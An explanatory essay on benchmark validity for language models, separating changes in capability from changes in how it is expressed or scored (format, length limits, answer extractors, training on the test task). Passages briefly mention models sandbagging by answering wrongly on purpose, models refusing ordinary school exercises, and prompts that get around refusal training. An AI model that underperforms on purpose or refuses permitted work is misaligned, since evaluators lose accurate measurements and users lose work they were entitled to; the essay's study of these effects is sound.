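# Changing a model's capability versus changing how the capability is expressed or measured

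## A benchmark score as the end of a causal chain

Researchers who evaluate large language models distinguish between changing what a model can do and changing how that ability shows up in a test score. Either change can move the score by the same amount. The distinction matters most to people who want to know what a test measures. The natural way to find out is to change the ability and see whether the score changes too, but most methods for changing a model also change other things that affect the score.

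A large language model is a neural network whose developers trained it to predict the next word in enormous quantities of human writing. To find out what such a system can do, people usually give it a benchmark, which Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes as a curated selection of questions and answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks with the tests that psychologists give to people: the model is the test taker, each question is an item, and the result is a score. On an arithmetic benchmark the marking is simple. Each of the n items earns a mark s of 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average:

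score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, has 1,319 test items, so each item is worth just under 0.08 percentage points.

The safest conclusion to draw from such an average is an estimate of how the model would do on further problems from the same population, provided that the items are a large random sample of that population and the developers did not train the model on them. Most readers of benchmark results want to conclude more than this, which Freiesleben and Zezulka argue requires extra assumptions. Kearns points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, and hardly at all about its result on one particular mathematics benchmark. They care about a capability, meaning what a model would succeed at under stated conditions if it understood the task and applied its abilities. In test theory, a capability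 is one kind of attribute, a property of the test taker that the makers of a test want to measure.

### Ways of changing a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower body of material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or a person rates them, and the algorithm makes the highly rated kinds more probable.

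Other methods are meant to make smaller changes. Model editing alters selected weights to change a particular piece of knowledge, so that the model, for example, places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a pattern of numbers to the network's internal activity while it runs, which might make its answers more cautious or more cheerful. Unlearning is meant to remove some knowledge or skill, such as how to grow a pathogen, without changing anything else.

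In every case the experimenter directly controls only the weights or internal activity. Whether a capability changed as a result has to be established separately, even when the method's name suggests an answer.

### What makes a test valid

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that for a test to measure an attribute, the attribute must exist and variation in it must cause variation in the scores. We can call this view test realism.

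Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives a longer version of the argument. It treats validity as a yes-or-no matter. A test is valid for an attribute if differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores, and how precisely they do so is a separate question. The attribute need not be the only cause. For example, judging the genetic quality of grass seed by the height of the grass is valid because better seed grows taller grass. If a gardener has mown half the lawn, mowing also affects the heights, and Borsboom accepts the odd consequence that the procedure is also valid for detecting lawn mowers. By the same reasoning, dyslexia, motivation and reading ability affect IQ scores alongside intelligence. Likewise, showing that the layout of a model's answers affects its benchmark score does not refute the benchmark's validity for arithmetic,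 because arithmetic ability could affect the score too.

Two older accounts have no such causal requirement. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) held that an attribute gets its meaning from its place in a system of laws, which they called a nomological network. On this approach, a test counts as an intelligence test if its scores correlate with other measures as the theory of intelligence predicts, for instance positively with general knowledge. The test theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later shifted the focus to how people use scores, asking whether evidence and argument justify a given interpretation and the decisions based on it.

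In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares all three accounts as foundations for testing language models and prefers the network account, partly because of doubts that capabilities are real attributes of models. The accounts can be compatible, though. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal view as a theory of what validity is and the argument-based view as guidance on how to establish it.

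### Why correlations are not enough

Borsboom uses everyday examples to argue that a correlation between two things does not make a measure of one a measure of the other. The loudness of thunder tracks the brightness of lightning almost perfectly, because both depend on the distance and strength of the electrical discharge, but measuring the thunder does not measure the lightning. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but nobody would accept a bathroom scale as a measure of height.

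Benchmark scores can rise and fall together for reasons other than general ability. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models, in which scores on different benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average. A single factor, a hypothetical quantity inferred statistically from correlated scores, accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Bigger models do better at most things, and Kearns argues that factors of this kind often turn out to be stand-ins for model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained a quarter of the variation in the factor, which leaves room for other shared causes. For example, a habit of following instructions about answer format would raise a model's score on every benchmark with a strict marking program. Kearns proposes a better statistical model that separates size from capability. Because it also relies on existing leaderboard results, it can show which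 scores go together but not what would happen if someone changed a capability.

*Problems in Causation and Validity*, a chapter of *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory*, says that one advantage of a causal reading is that it gives people a reason to expect changes in the attribute to produce changes in the answers to items. If a researcher improves a model's arithmetic and alters nothing else, the score on a valid arithmetic test should go up. Psychologists can seldom run an experiment like this because nobody knows how to raise an adult's intelligence temporarily, so Borsboom did not make experimental control a condition of validity. The experiment looks easy with a language model, because a researcher can copy the model, alter the copy and give both versions the same items.

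Cronbach and Meehl regarded a retest after a deliberate intervention as stronger evidence than a retest after whatever happened to occur between the two tests. They also recognised that a rise in scores can be ambiguous, and illustrated this with a distinction from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. When coaching raises pupils' scores on a mental test, the same rise could mean that it improved their intellectual functioning in school, which would count in the test's favour, or that it improved only their test taking, which would count against the test.

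The second result is a little less damning under Borsboom's definition than Cronbach and Meehl suppose. It shows that the scores respond to test-taking skill, but not whether they also respond to intellectual functioning. A coaching experiment supports the claim of validity only if the coaching changes the attribute and affects the scores only through that change. Philosophers of causation have made this condition precise.

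### From capability to score

The practical lesson that Borsboom and colleagues drew from their definition was that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores. For a language model and a benchmark, those processes form a chain:

capability → reading the item → using the capability → willingness to answer → written format → extraction → score

The measurement pathway is the whole chain. Expression is the part between having the capability and producing an answer that a program can score. Words such as "reading" and "willingness" describe patterns in the model's output and imply nothing about an inner life.

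A small model might score 40% on a 1,000-item arithmetic benchmark, then 60% after its developers fine-tune it on worked arithmetic problems. The number of answers marked correct rises from 400 to 600, and a change at any link in the causal chain that produces those marks could account for the whole difference.

The fine-tuning may have taught the model arithmetic. Perhaps it used to lose track of carried digits in long multiplications, however anyone phrased the question, and now carries out the procedure correctly on numbers that appeared nowhere in its training material. The numbers must be new because, if the training data included the benchmark's own items, a fault that evaluators call contamination, the model can earn marks by recalling the answers without doing the arithmetic.

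The model may also have been able to do the sums all along but misread the items. It might take "how many more" to mean "how many altogether". A network trained only to continue text may well respond to a question by writing another question. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about students. Once an observer sees that they often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score can no longer be taken simply as a sign of weak mathematics.

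Small changes to a prompt can have a large effect on a benchmark score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, put the same five example questions before each of 1,000 multiple-choice items and varied only the order of the examples. Across five orders, the score of one unchanged model ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. We can't tell from this experiment which link in the chain the order affected, but the 34-point spread is wider than the 20 points at issue in the arithmetic case.

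A model may also understand an item but fail to use a capability it has. For example, it might answer 47 × 86 immediately and get it wrong, although it would have reached 4,042 by writing out the steps. Fine-tuning on worked solutions could make it write out the steps by default. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures this kind of unevenness separately, defining for each question an "accessibility" that reflects how a model fares across different phrasings. Two models with nearly the same accuracy on one wording per question can differ in how reliably they succeed when the wording changes.

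A model can also score below its ability because it does not answer questions it could get right. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a model that treats school exercises as attempts to cheat will lose marks each time it refuses. Fine-tuning on arithmetic could remove these refusals. Some models give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, either strategically or because someone trained them to, which researchers call sandbagging. Training that stopped sandbagging would raise the score without making the model better at arithmetic.

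A limit on the length of a model's answers can also lower its score. Verma ran one unchanged model on GSM8K under different limits, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). With a limit of eight tokens, the model scored 0.08%, or one item out of 1,319. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, and the limit cut off 59.2% of its answers. At 1,024 it scored 93.18%. Fine-tuning can also raise the score while the limit stays the same. If training makes a model's solutions shorter, more of them will fit under the limit, and the score will rise even though the model has become no better at math.

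After the model writes its response, a program called an answer extractor finds the final answer in the text and passes it on for marking. Verma ran three extractors on the same stored set of model answers and got scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The extractor that gave the lowest score sometimes picked a number from the middle of a calculation. A model's score under that extractor would rise if the model learned to state its result once, at the end, in a standard phrase, but it would also rise if the model learned nothing and the evaluators switched to one of the other two extractors between runs. The comparison with the answer key can also introduce errors, because a program that compares characters literally will mark 18.0 wrong if the key has 18.

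A little algebra shows how poorly the total identifies its causes. Let c be the share of items within the model's capability. Let r, u, w, f and e be the shares that then survive reading, use, willingness, format and extraction, each counted among the items that survived the link before. Leaving aside lucky guesses and memorised answers,

score = c × r × u × w × f × e

The benchmark gives one number, but the formula has six unknowns. Going from 40 to 60 is a 50% increase, so a 50% increase in any one factor would explain the entire gain. For example, either capability or willingness could have risen from 0.6 to 0.9.

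The score can rise while the capability shrinks. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the items, but only half of those are marked correct. It scores 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. Fine-tuning then damages its arithmetic slightly, so that it can solve only 75% of the items, but also makes its answers tidier, so that 80% of those are marked correct. It now scores 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

More items of the same kind would not help, since they would only make the scores of 40 and 60 more precise. A second arithmetic benchmark would help only a little if it used the same layout and extractor, because tidier answers would raise its scores too, even if the model were no better at arithmetic.

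## When a manipulation counts as changing the capability

If fine-tuning on worked arithmetic problems raises a model's score from 40 to 60, the rise supports the benchmark's validity only if the training improved the model's arithmetic and affected the score in no other way. The philosopher James Woodward turned this idea into a set of conditions in *Making Things Happen* (2003), which defends an interventionist theory of causation. According to the theory, X causes Y if a suitable manipulation of X, called an intervention, would change Y.

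A manipulation can change a capability and still be unsuitable for testing how that capability affects a score. Woodward's encyclopedia article, *Causation and Manipulability*, gives the example of a drug that does nothing for an illness, although patients who are given it recover faster because of the placebo effect. Fine-tuning could mislead researchers in the same way if it improved a model's arithmetic but raised the score only by making its answers tidier.

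### Woodward's four conditions

The article lists four conditions that a manipulation I must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y. The right-hand column applies them to a benchmark.

| | In general | When X is arithmetic ability and Y is a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | I is the only cause of X and overrides whatever set X before. | The training alone determines how good the model is at arithmetic. |
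| M2 | I does not cause Y by a route that avoids X. | The training affects the score only by way of arithmetic ability. |
| M3 | Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that avoids X. | Whatever led researchers to train this model has no separate effect on its score. |
| M4 | I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y. | The prompt, the length limit, the answer extractor and the model's other habits stay the same. |

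Taken literally, M1 is too strict for fine-tuning, because a model's arithmetic still depends partly on its earlier training. Comparing two copies of one model gets around the problem. Both copies start with the same weights, so any difference in their arithmetic comes from the fine-tuning. The article accordingly suggests defining a causal effect as a difference between two settings of X in the same background circumstances B:

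effect = Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

Here "do" marks a value that an experimenter sets rather than observes. If the fine-tuning was an intervention, the effect in our example is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The same improvement in arithmetic might raise the score by more or fewer points under a different length limit, which is why the formula includes B.

M3 concerns how researchers choose what to manipulate. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't cause storms. But if an experimenter looks up the air pressure and sets the needle to match it, low readings will still precede storms as if they caused them. A similar problem could arise if a company gave extra arithmetic training only to its largest models. Large models may follow formatting instructions better anyway, so comparing trained and untrained models would mix the effects of training and size. Training only one of two identical copies of a model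 avoids this.

Researchers can meet part of M4 by using the same prompt, length limit and extractor for both copies. They have much less control over how training changes a model's habits, which is also where M2 is likely to fail.

### Through the capability or beside it

Econometricians call a requirement like M2 an exclusion restriction, because it excludes every other route from the manipulation to the outcome. To write it in symbols, let z be 1 for the fine-tuned copy and 0 for the original, and let c be a level of the capability. Y(z, c) is the score the model would get if someone fixed both z and c and let everything else follow. The exclusion restriction is then

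Y(1, c) = Y(0, c) for every c

In words, if two copies are equally good at arithmetic, it makes no difference to their scores which of them had the training.

The restriction allows changes that the capability itself causes. A model that has become better at arithmetic may make fewer false starts, so its solutions get shorter and more of them fit within the length limit. The resulting gain in score still comes from better arithmetic. If the model has only picked up the brevity of its training examples, the same shortening violates the restriction. We can't determine which happened by measuring answer length.

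A manipulation can therefore affect a score in three ways:

- through the capability: training → capability → score
- beside the capability: training → expression → score
- both ways at once

Teaching a model to carry digits, and changing nothing else, would change its arithmetic capability, while teaching it to put its result at the end would change only how that capability is expressed or measured. Most fine-tuning probably does some of both. In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) call manipulations that change several variables at once "fat-handed", and argue that manipulations of psychological variables are typically fat-handed.

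When training works both ways, its two effects can have opposite signs. Take again the model whose arithmetic deteriorates while its answers get tidier. The share of items it can solve, c, falls from 0.80 to 0.75, and the share of those that earn a mark, m, rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Since the score is c × m, we can split the change into two parts:

- through the capability: (0.75 − 0.80) × 0.50 = −0.025
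- beside the capability: 0.75 × (0.80 − 0.50) = +0.225

Together they add up to the 20-point gain. The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If we count the tidier answers first, the parts are +0.24 and −0.04, because losing the ability to solve an item lowers the score more when solved items are more likely to earn a mark.

A manipulation that changes both a capability and its expression can make the capability and a score rise together even when the capability has no effect on the score. Suppose that training on neat solutions teaches a model to carry digits and also makes its answers tidier. Its score on a benchmark of one-digit sums would rise only because of the tidier answers, since none of the items requires carrying. The capability and the score would be correlated because the training improved both. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*,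 points out that an outcome of this kind stops tracking the attribute as soon as the attribute varies for some other reason. In the example, later training that improved only carrying would not change the score.

Researchers can sometimes detect a violation of the exclusion restriction with statistical comparisons across items, but they first have to decide which changes count as changes in the capability.

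### What a capability is

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the idea, which philosophers have discussed since the early twentieth century, that someone has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. Accounts like this are dispositional, meaning that they treat an ability as something like fragility, which a vase has even if nobody ever drops it.

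Their example is an imaginary expert called Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. If he has seen all the vases before and memorised their labels, a perfect result is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. A good definition of capability has to allow for both cases.

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for choosing each next token. "Trying" means only that the output is best explained as an attempt at the task, and they leave open whether models are agents in any deeper sense.

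They also offer a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. If it is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded to ask for "the sum of" the numbers. If a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be correct. But it would still be 57 if the first number were 24, so it doesn't count as an attempt at addition. Evaluators following this approach discard such outputs, calculate the success rate on the rest, and repeat this under several sets of background conditions. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set.

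Many manipulations are fairly easy to classify this way. Training a model to refuse less produces more attempts but need not make each attempt more likely to succeed, whereas teaching it to carry digits does make its attempts at arithmetic more likely to succeed. Formatting can still affect whether a success is marked as one. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between versions because of a superficial change in how it formatted its code.

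Other definitions depend more directly on average performance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average performance across many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items, and warns that a single failure may be due to ambiguous wording or a fault in parsing the answer. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated errors like these, but not of a fault that affects a whole group. If an extractor dropped every minus sign, a model could consistently be marked wrong on sums with negative answers, even when it solved them correctly.

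*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) builds intervention into the definition. It breaks a task into steps, some of which are prerequisites for others. The capability for a step is the probability of success when experimenters set the state of its prerequisites:

capability = P(success on the step | do(prerequisites = a))

Experimenters can give the model correct results for the earlier steps, false results, or none. Suppose a model has to read two numbers off a chart and add them. If it gets the sum right half the time unaided, and nine times in ten when given the numbers, most of its failures come from reading the chart. But this method separates a step only from the prerequisites that researchers have listed, so a tendency to refuse would still lower the result unless they listed that too.

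### Hard cases

Some models get 47 × 86 wrong when they have to answer immediately but right when they write out the steps. Harding and Sharadin treat a request for written reasoning as a change in background conditions, like turning up the lights for Kevin. On their account, a model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under some conditions. But when they compare prompting methods, they say that written reasoning doesn't affect whether the model tries and makes it more likely to succeed when it does, which sounds more like an increase in ability than a change in conditions.

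Whether a manipulation changes a capability is mostly clear once we state the conditions under which the model is supposed to have that capability. If the capability is multiplying when the model can write out the steps, then fine-tuning it to write them out by default changes only how the capability is expressed. If the capability is multiplying in one step, training changes it only by making the model's immediate answers correct.

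Suppose next that a model solves a problem once in 200 samples, which are separate attempts with some randomness in word choice. Harding and Sharadin require reliability, partly because of an imaginary model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It could eventually produce any answer, but it would be odd to credit it with any interesting abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise sets a minimum probability of success to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. Problems that a model solves rarely, but more often than almost never, fall between those two categories.

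Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, would often classify the same case differently. They ask whether a behaviour lies within a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce on a finite budget. A nonzero probability is not enough, because language models give some probability to a great many token sequences. But if the model sometimes succeeds under repeated sampling, training that makes success common counts as elicitation, which means drawing out a capability the model already has.

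Their formula shows how large the effect of such training can be. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, the algorithm rewards good answers and penalises departures from the original model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. If p₀ is the probability of an answer before training and q its probability at the optimum, then for a right answer a and a wrong answer b with rewards R,

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

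In this example, a stands for all right answers together and b for all wrong ones. If the model succeeds once in 200 attempts, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 199, and their natural logarithm is about −5.3. With a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones, and β = 0.1, the second term adds 10, which brings the log-odds to about 4.7. The success rate therefore rises from 0.5% to 99%, although the formula only redistributes probability among answers the model could already give.

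Whether this is elicitation depends on the sampling budget. At a success rate of one in 200, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in 10 samples, 63% in 200 and 99% in 1,000. Li and Liu accept that accessibility is relative to the original model, the sampling method, the way evaluators recognise success and the amount of compute. The same training could therefore count as creating a capability with a budget of 10 samples but as eliciting one with a budget of 1,000.

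It also matters whether the rare success is a coincidence. If a model answers 4,042 to 47 × 86 once in 200 tries, evaluators can change the question to 47 × 87 and see how often it still answers 4,042. If that answer is just as common, the original success was probably luck. Also, someone who uses an answer key to pick out the one correct sample is supplying some of the needed knowledge.

The remaining hard case is a model that fails until it has trained on one example. Harding and Sharadin regard fine-tuning as producing a new model, so strictly speaking the success belongs to the new model. They add that if very little further training is enough for success, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The evidence is stronger when one example could hardly teach what the test requires, such as a general method for multiplying, than when it easily could, such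 as a telephone number. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal framework for determining whether fine-tuning surfaces latent capabilities or teaches new ones.

### The boundary depends on the claim

Suppose a test asks a model 100 questions about toxic chemicals. The model refuses 70 and answers the other 30, getting 27 right. After fine-tuning, it refuses only 10 and answers 90, getting 81 right. Its score has tripled, but it got 90% of its attempted answers right both times. This suggests that the fine-tuning made the model refuse less often without changing the capability being tested, its knowledge of toxic chemicals.

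If researchers used the same questions to measure willingness to refuse, the training would lower the score from 70 to 10 by changing the attribute being measured. Chemical knowledge could then interfere with the measurement. For example, if the marking program counts harmless wrong answers as refusals, a model that learns some chemistry will seem less willing to refuse. So we can't say whether a manipulation changes "the capability" or its "expression" until we specify what the test is supposed to measure.

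The steady 90% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have refused the harder questions before training. If so, its attempts before and after training are not comparable. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a model's ability when it attempts only a narrow range of questions.

They apply their account to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to make models less likely to produce harmful text. They argue that it mostly changes whether a model tries to produce such text, and leaves its ability to do so intact. Their reasons are that the method involves few updates to the model's weights compared with earlier training, its algorithms penalise large departures from the original model, later fine-tuning easily undoes its effects, and suitable prompts can get around them.

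Harding and Sharadin's definition would have a problem if this training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest amending the definition to require that the action be practically available to the model, which they would measure by how likely the model is to produce text that carries it out. With this amendment, a large enough reduction in willingness counts as a loss of ability.

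Whether a manipulation changes the capability also depends on whether the claim is about the model or the whole product. If a company adds a filter that blocks all hate speech in a model's output, the product cannot produce hate speech, but the model inside it still can. The product's capability matters when deciding whether to release it, while the model's own capability matters if thieves might copy the weights.

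*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) describes a similar gap between what models can write and what they do write. Three models rarely included non-causal content in stories and problem solving, but fulfilled 80–87% of explicit requests for it. Those requests were not designed to estimate frequencies, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Training that made such content more common would count as changing how a capability is expressed if the test measures what the models can write, but as changing the measured attribute itself if the test measures what they tend to write.

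### What each result implies

If researchers change only the layout of a model's answers and its arithmetic score goes up, the score is contaminated by layout, meaning that something other than arithmetic ability affects it. (Evaluators also use "contamination" for benchmark items leaking into training data, which is a different problem.) Under test realism, the benchmark can still be valid, because arithmetic ability can affect the score even if layout does too.

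Removing a formatting problem can make a benchmark respond more strongly to the capability. Suppose score = c × m, where c is the model's arithmetic capability and m is the fraction of it that shows up in the score. Raising c by 0.10 then adds 5 points when m is 0.50 and 8 points when m is 0.80. If m is zero, because the model refuses every item or the length limit cuts off every answer, improving the model's arithmetic doesn't change the score. An expression problem can therefore make a test useless for one model under one set of conditions, even if the test works well in other cases. If changing the layout has no effect on the score, that suggests layout isn't a problem, but it doesn't show that the score responds to arithmetic.

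A change in score after training meant to improve the capability is more useful, as long as the capability did improve and the exclusion restriction holds. If the capability improved but the restriction fails, we can't tell how much of the gain, if any, came through the capability, but the result does not count against the benchmark.

If the score stays the same after training, the test may be insensitive to the capability, or the training may not have changed the capability. A test can be insensitive over only part of its range, as when a model already gets every item right. Training may also improve the capability but worsen its expression, so that the two effects cancel. For example, if the capability c rises from 0.60 to 0.75 while its expression m falls from 0.80 to 0.64, the score c × m is 48% before and after, even though the test is sensitive to the capability.

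Health researchers face the same ambiguity. *Is there nothing more practical than a good theory?* argues that any conclusion from an intervention depends on how successfully the intervention changed its target, whether or not the predicted effect appears. It recommends checking that staff delivered the programme properly, that participants recognised its emphasis, and that it altered the intended thoughts or feelings.

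*Designing theoretically-informed implementation interventions* gives the example of an educational programme for doctors about cholesterol-lowering drugs that has no effect on what they prescribe. The programme was supposed to work by increasing their knowledge of recent research and changing their concerns about side effects, so researchers need to measure both. Those measurements would show whether the programme failed to teach the doctors anything. If they learned a great deal but prescribed as before, lack of knowledge was probably not the obstacle. Similarly, if training a model in arithmetic doesn't change its benchmark score, researchers need to test its arithmetic separately before blaming either the training or the benchmark.

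### The circularity problem

That check requires another valid measure of arithmetic ability. According to test realism, a measure is valid only if changes in the ability cause changes in its results. The direct way to establish this is to change a model's arithmetic ability and see whether the results change, but researchers then need yet another measure to confirm that the ability changed.

The circularity arises when researchers try to find out whether a particular manipulation was an intervention. They have to know that it changed the capability, and they can't use the disputed benchmark to establish that. Woodward's definition of an intervention isn't circular in this way. *Causation and Manipulability* concedes that the definition uses causal terms, but points out that it doesn't presuppose the relationship under investigation. For example, we can say what it would be to intervene on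 a model's arithmetic ability without assuming that this ability affects the benchmark score.

Eronen and Bringmann point out that psychologists can measure psychological variables only indirectly, which makes it hard to verify what their manipulations changed. They cite research on ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. One of the most common ways to induce it is to have people cross out letters according to complicated rules. When Wimmer and colleagues tested this task in 2019, they found no evidence that it affected self-control.

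Language models are easier to study in that researchers' access to artificial networks is limited only by how much computation their tools require, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In a simple circuit, an experimenter can hold one component at 1 and see exactly what else changes. But arithmetic ability is not a labeled component. Someone who thinks that a certain pattern of internal activity is the ability to carry digits needs evidence, and much of it will come from the model's performance on sums.

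Researchers can use several measures that require a model to express the capability in different ways. They might have it choose among four answers, write a number, and find the mistake in someone else's calculation. If training improves performance on all three, tidier layout is an unlikely explanation, because it would not help much with multiple choice.

Researchers can also use a placebo group. They train one copy of the model on solutions to long multiplications and another on the same number of solutions in the same layout, but to problems the model could already solve. If the original model scores 40, the placebo copy 55 and the copy trained on multiplication 60, then better arithmetic accounts for only 5 of the 20 points gained, assuming that both kinds of training had the same effect on how the model expresses its capability and that the easy problems taught it no arithmetic. To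 check the second assumption, researchers again need a measure of arithmetic ability.

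## Changes in how the model reads test items

A model must treat a test item as an arithmetic problem before it can apply its arithmetic skill. Training can change how the model does this without changing the skill itself. The model may learn what kind of task a benchmark contains, or learn to handle an incidental requirement such as answering with a letter. Its training data may have included the test items. It may also come to encode the same text differently. Researchers have a check for each of these changes, but every check fails in some cases.

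### Learning the type of task

A model can score higher on a multiple-choice medical test without learning any medicine, simply by getting better at multiple-choice questions in general. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a wider practice, called training on the test task, in which developers use what they know about the tests while training a model. They can do this without using any of a benchmark's own items. Some developers mix question-and-answer exercises into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Others try several mixtures of pretraining text and compare the benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which a small program rates documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and developers keep the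 highest-rated tenth.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which developers have not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare models from before and after November 2023, the researchers fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

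A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, cₑ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are at equal pretraining compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on the same 600,000 or so mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and both gaps shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

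Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice material, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on this material removed the difference. The researchers compare this remedy to the response after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

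Some of the clearest evidence came from changing the question format. In a cloze evaluation, the prompt contains the question without the answer options. Evaluators calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. In the usual MMLU format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one. The table gives the gap between older and newer models, in points, on MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense).

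| | Cloze | Listed options | Listed options, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. If the newer models had known more, they should have done better in the cloze format too. Their advantage on MMLU seems to come mostly from handling multiple-choice questions better.

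### When practice teaches

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems could easily teach a model some mathematics. Suppose an older model scores 30% and a newer one 45%. Both might be able to solve half the problems, with the older model responding properly to 60% of those and the newer one to 90%. Training that raised both rates to 95% would then leave the models tied at 47.5%. Alternatively, both might respond properly to 60% of the problems they can solve, with the older model able to solve 50% and the newer one 75%. Training that taught both to solve 80% and made them equally familiar with the format would also leave them tied, but in this case the original gap reflected a real difference in capability, which the training removed.

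This is less of a worry for MMLU. Its practice questions are mostly reading comprehension, so the models can't have learned much law or chemistry from them, and the cloze results support this.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat the practice as an intervention that equalizes the models' training on the test task. They point out that this works only if the benefit of practice levels off and every model practises enough to reach that point, because otherwise a model that began with more training on the task would keep its advantage. They estimate that, apart from the effect of training on the test task, the newer models' advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. But the standard error for GSM8K was 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of several points.

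In a follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks then agreed more about which models were better, with average Kendall's τ rising from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the practice and 88% after it. Better agreement doesn't prove that the scores now reflect the intended capabilities, since all the benchmarks might be tracking model size.

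Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a measure of what models can achieve after adaptation, but still recommend direct testing to find out how a model will perform as it is. This seems right, but the practised score then measures a different attribute, because it depends partly on how quickly the model learns.

### Practice without an answer key

The choice of practice material can also greatly affect the outcome. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

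Their alternative uses only one correct answer. The model is first trained by reinforcement learning on a single labelled example, which teaches it the format. It then generates 32 answers to each benchmark question, and the algorithm rewards the most common answer, whether or not it is right. When Wang and Heckel repeated this with different labelled examples, accuracy varied by less than a point.

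They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions had led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the gap almost vanished. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the results for MATH500 were:

- base model: 0.6% before practice, 40.5% after
- version trained by reinforcement learning: 50.0% before, 46.3% after

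The lead fell from 49.4 points to about 6. The base model can reach 40% after one worked example and some unmarked practice, so its score of 0.6% probably wasn't due to a lack of mathematical ability.

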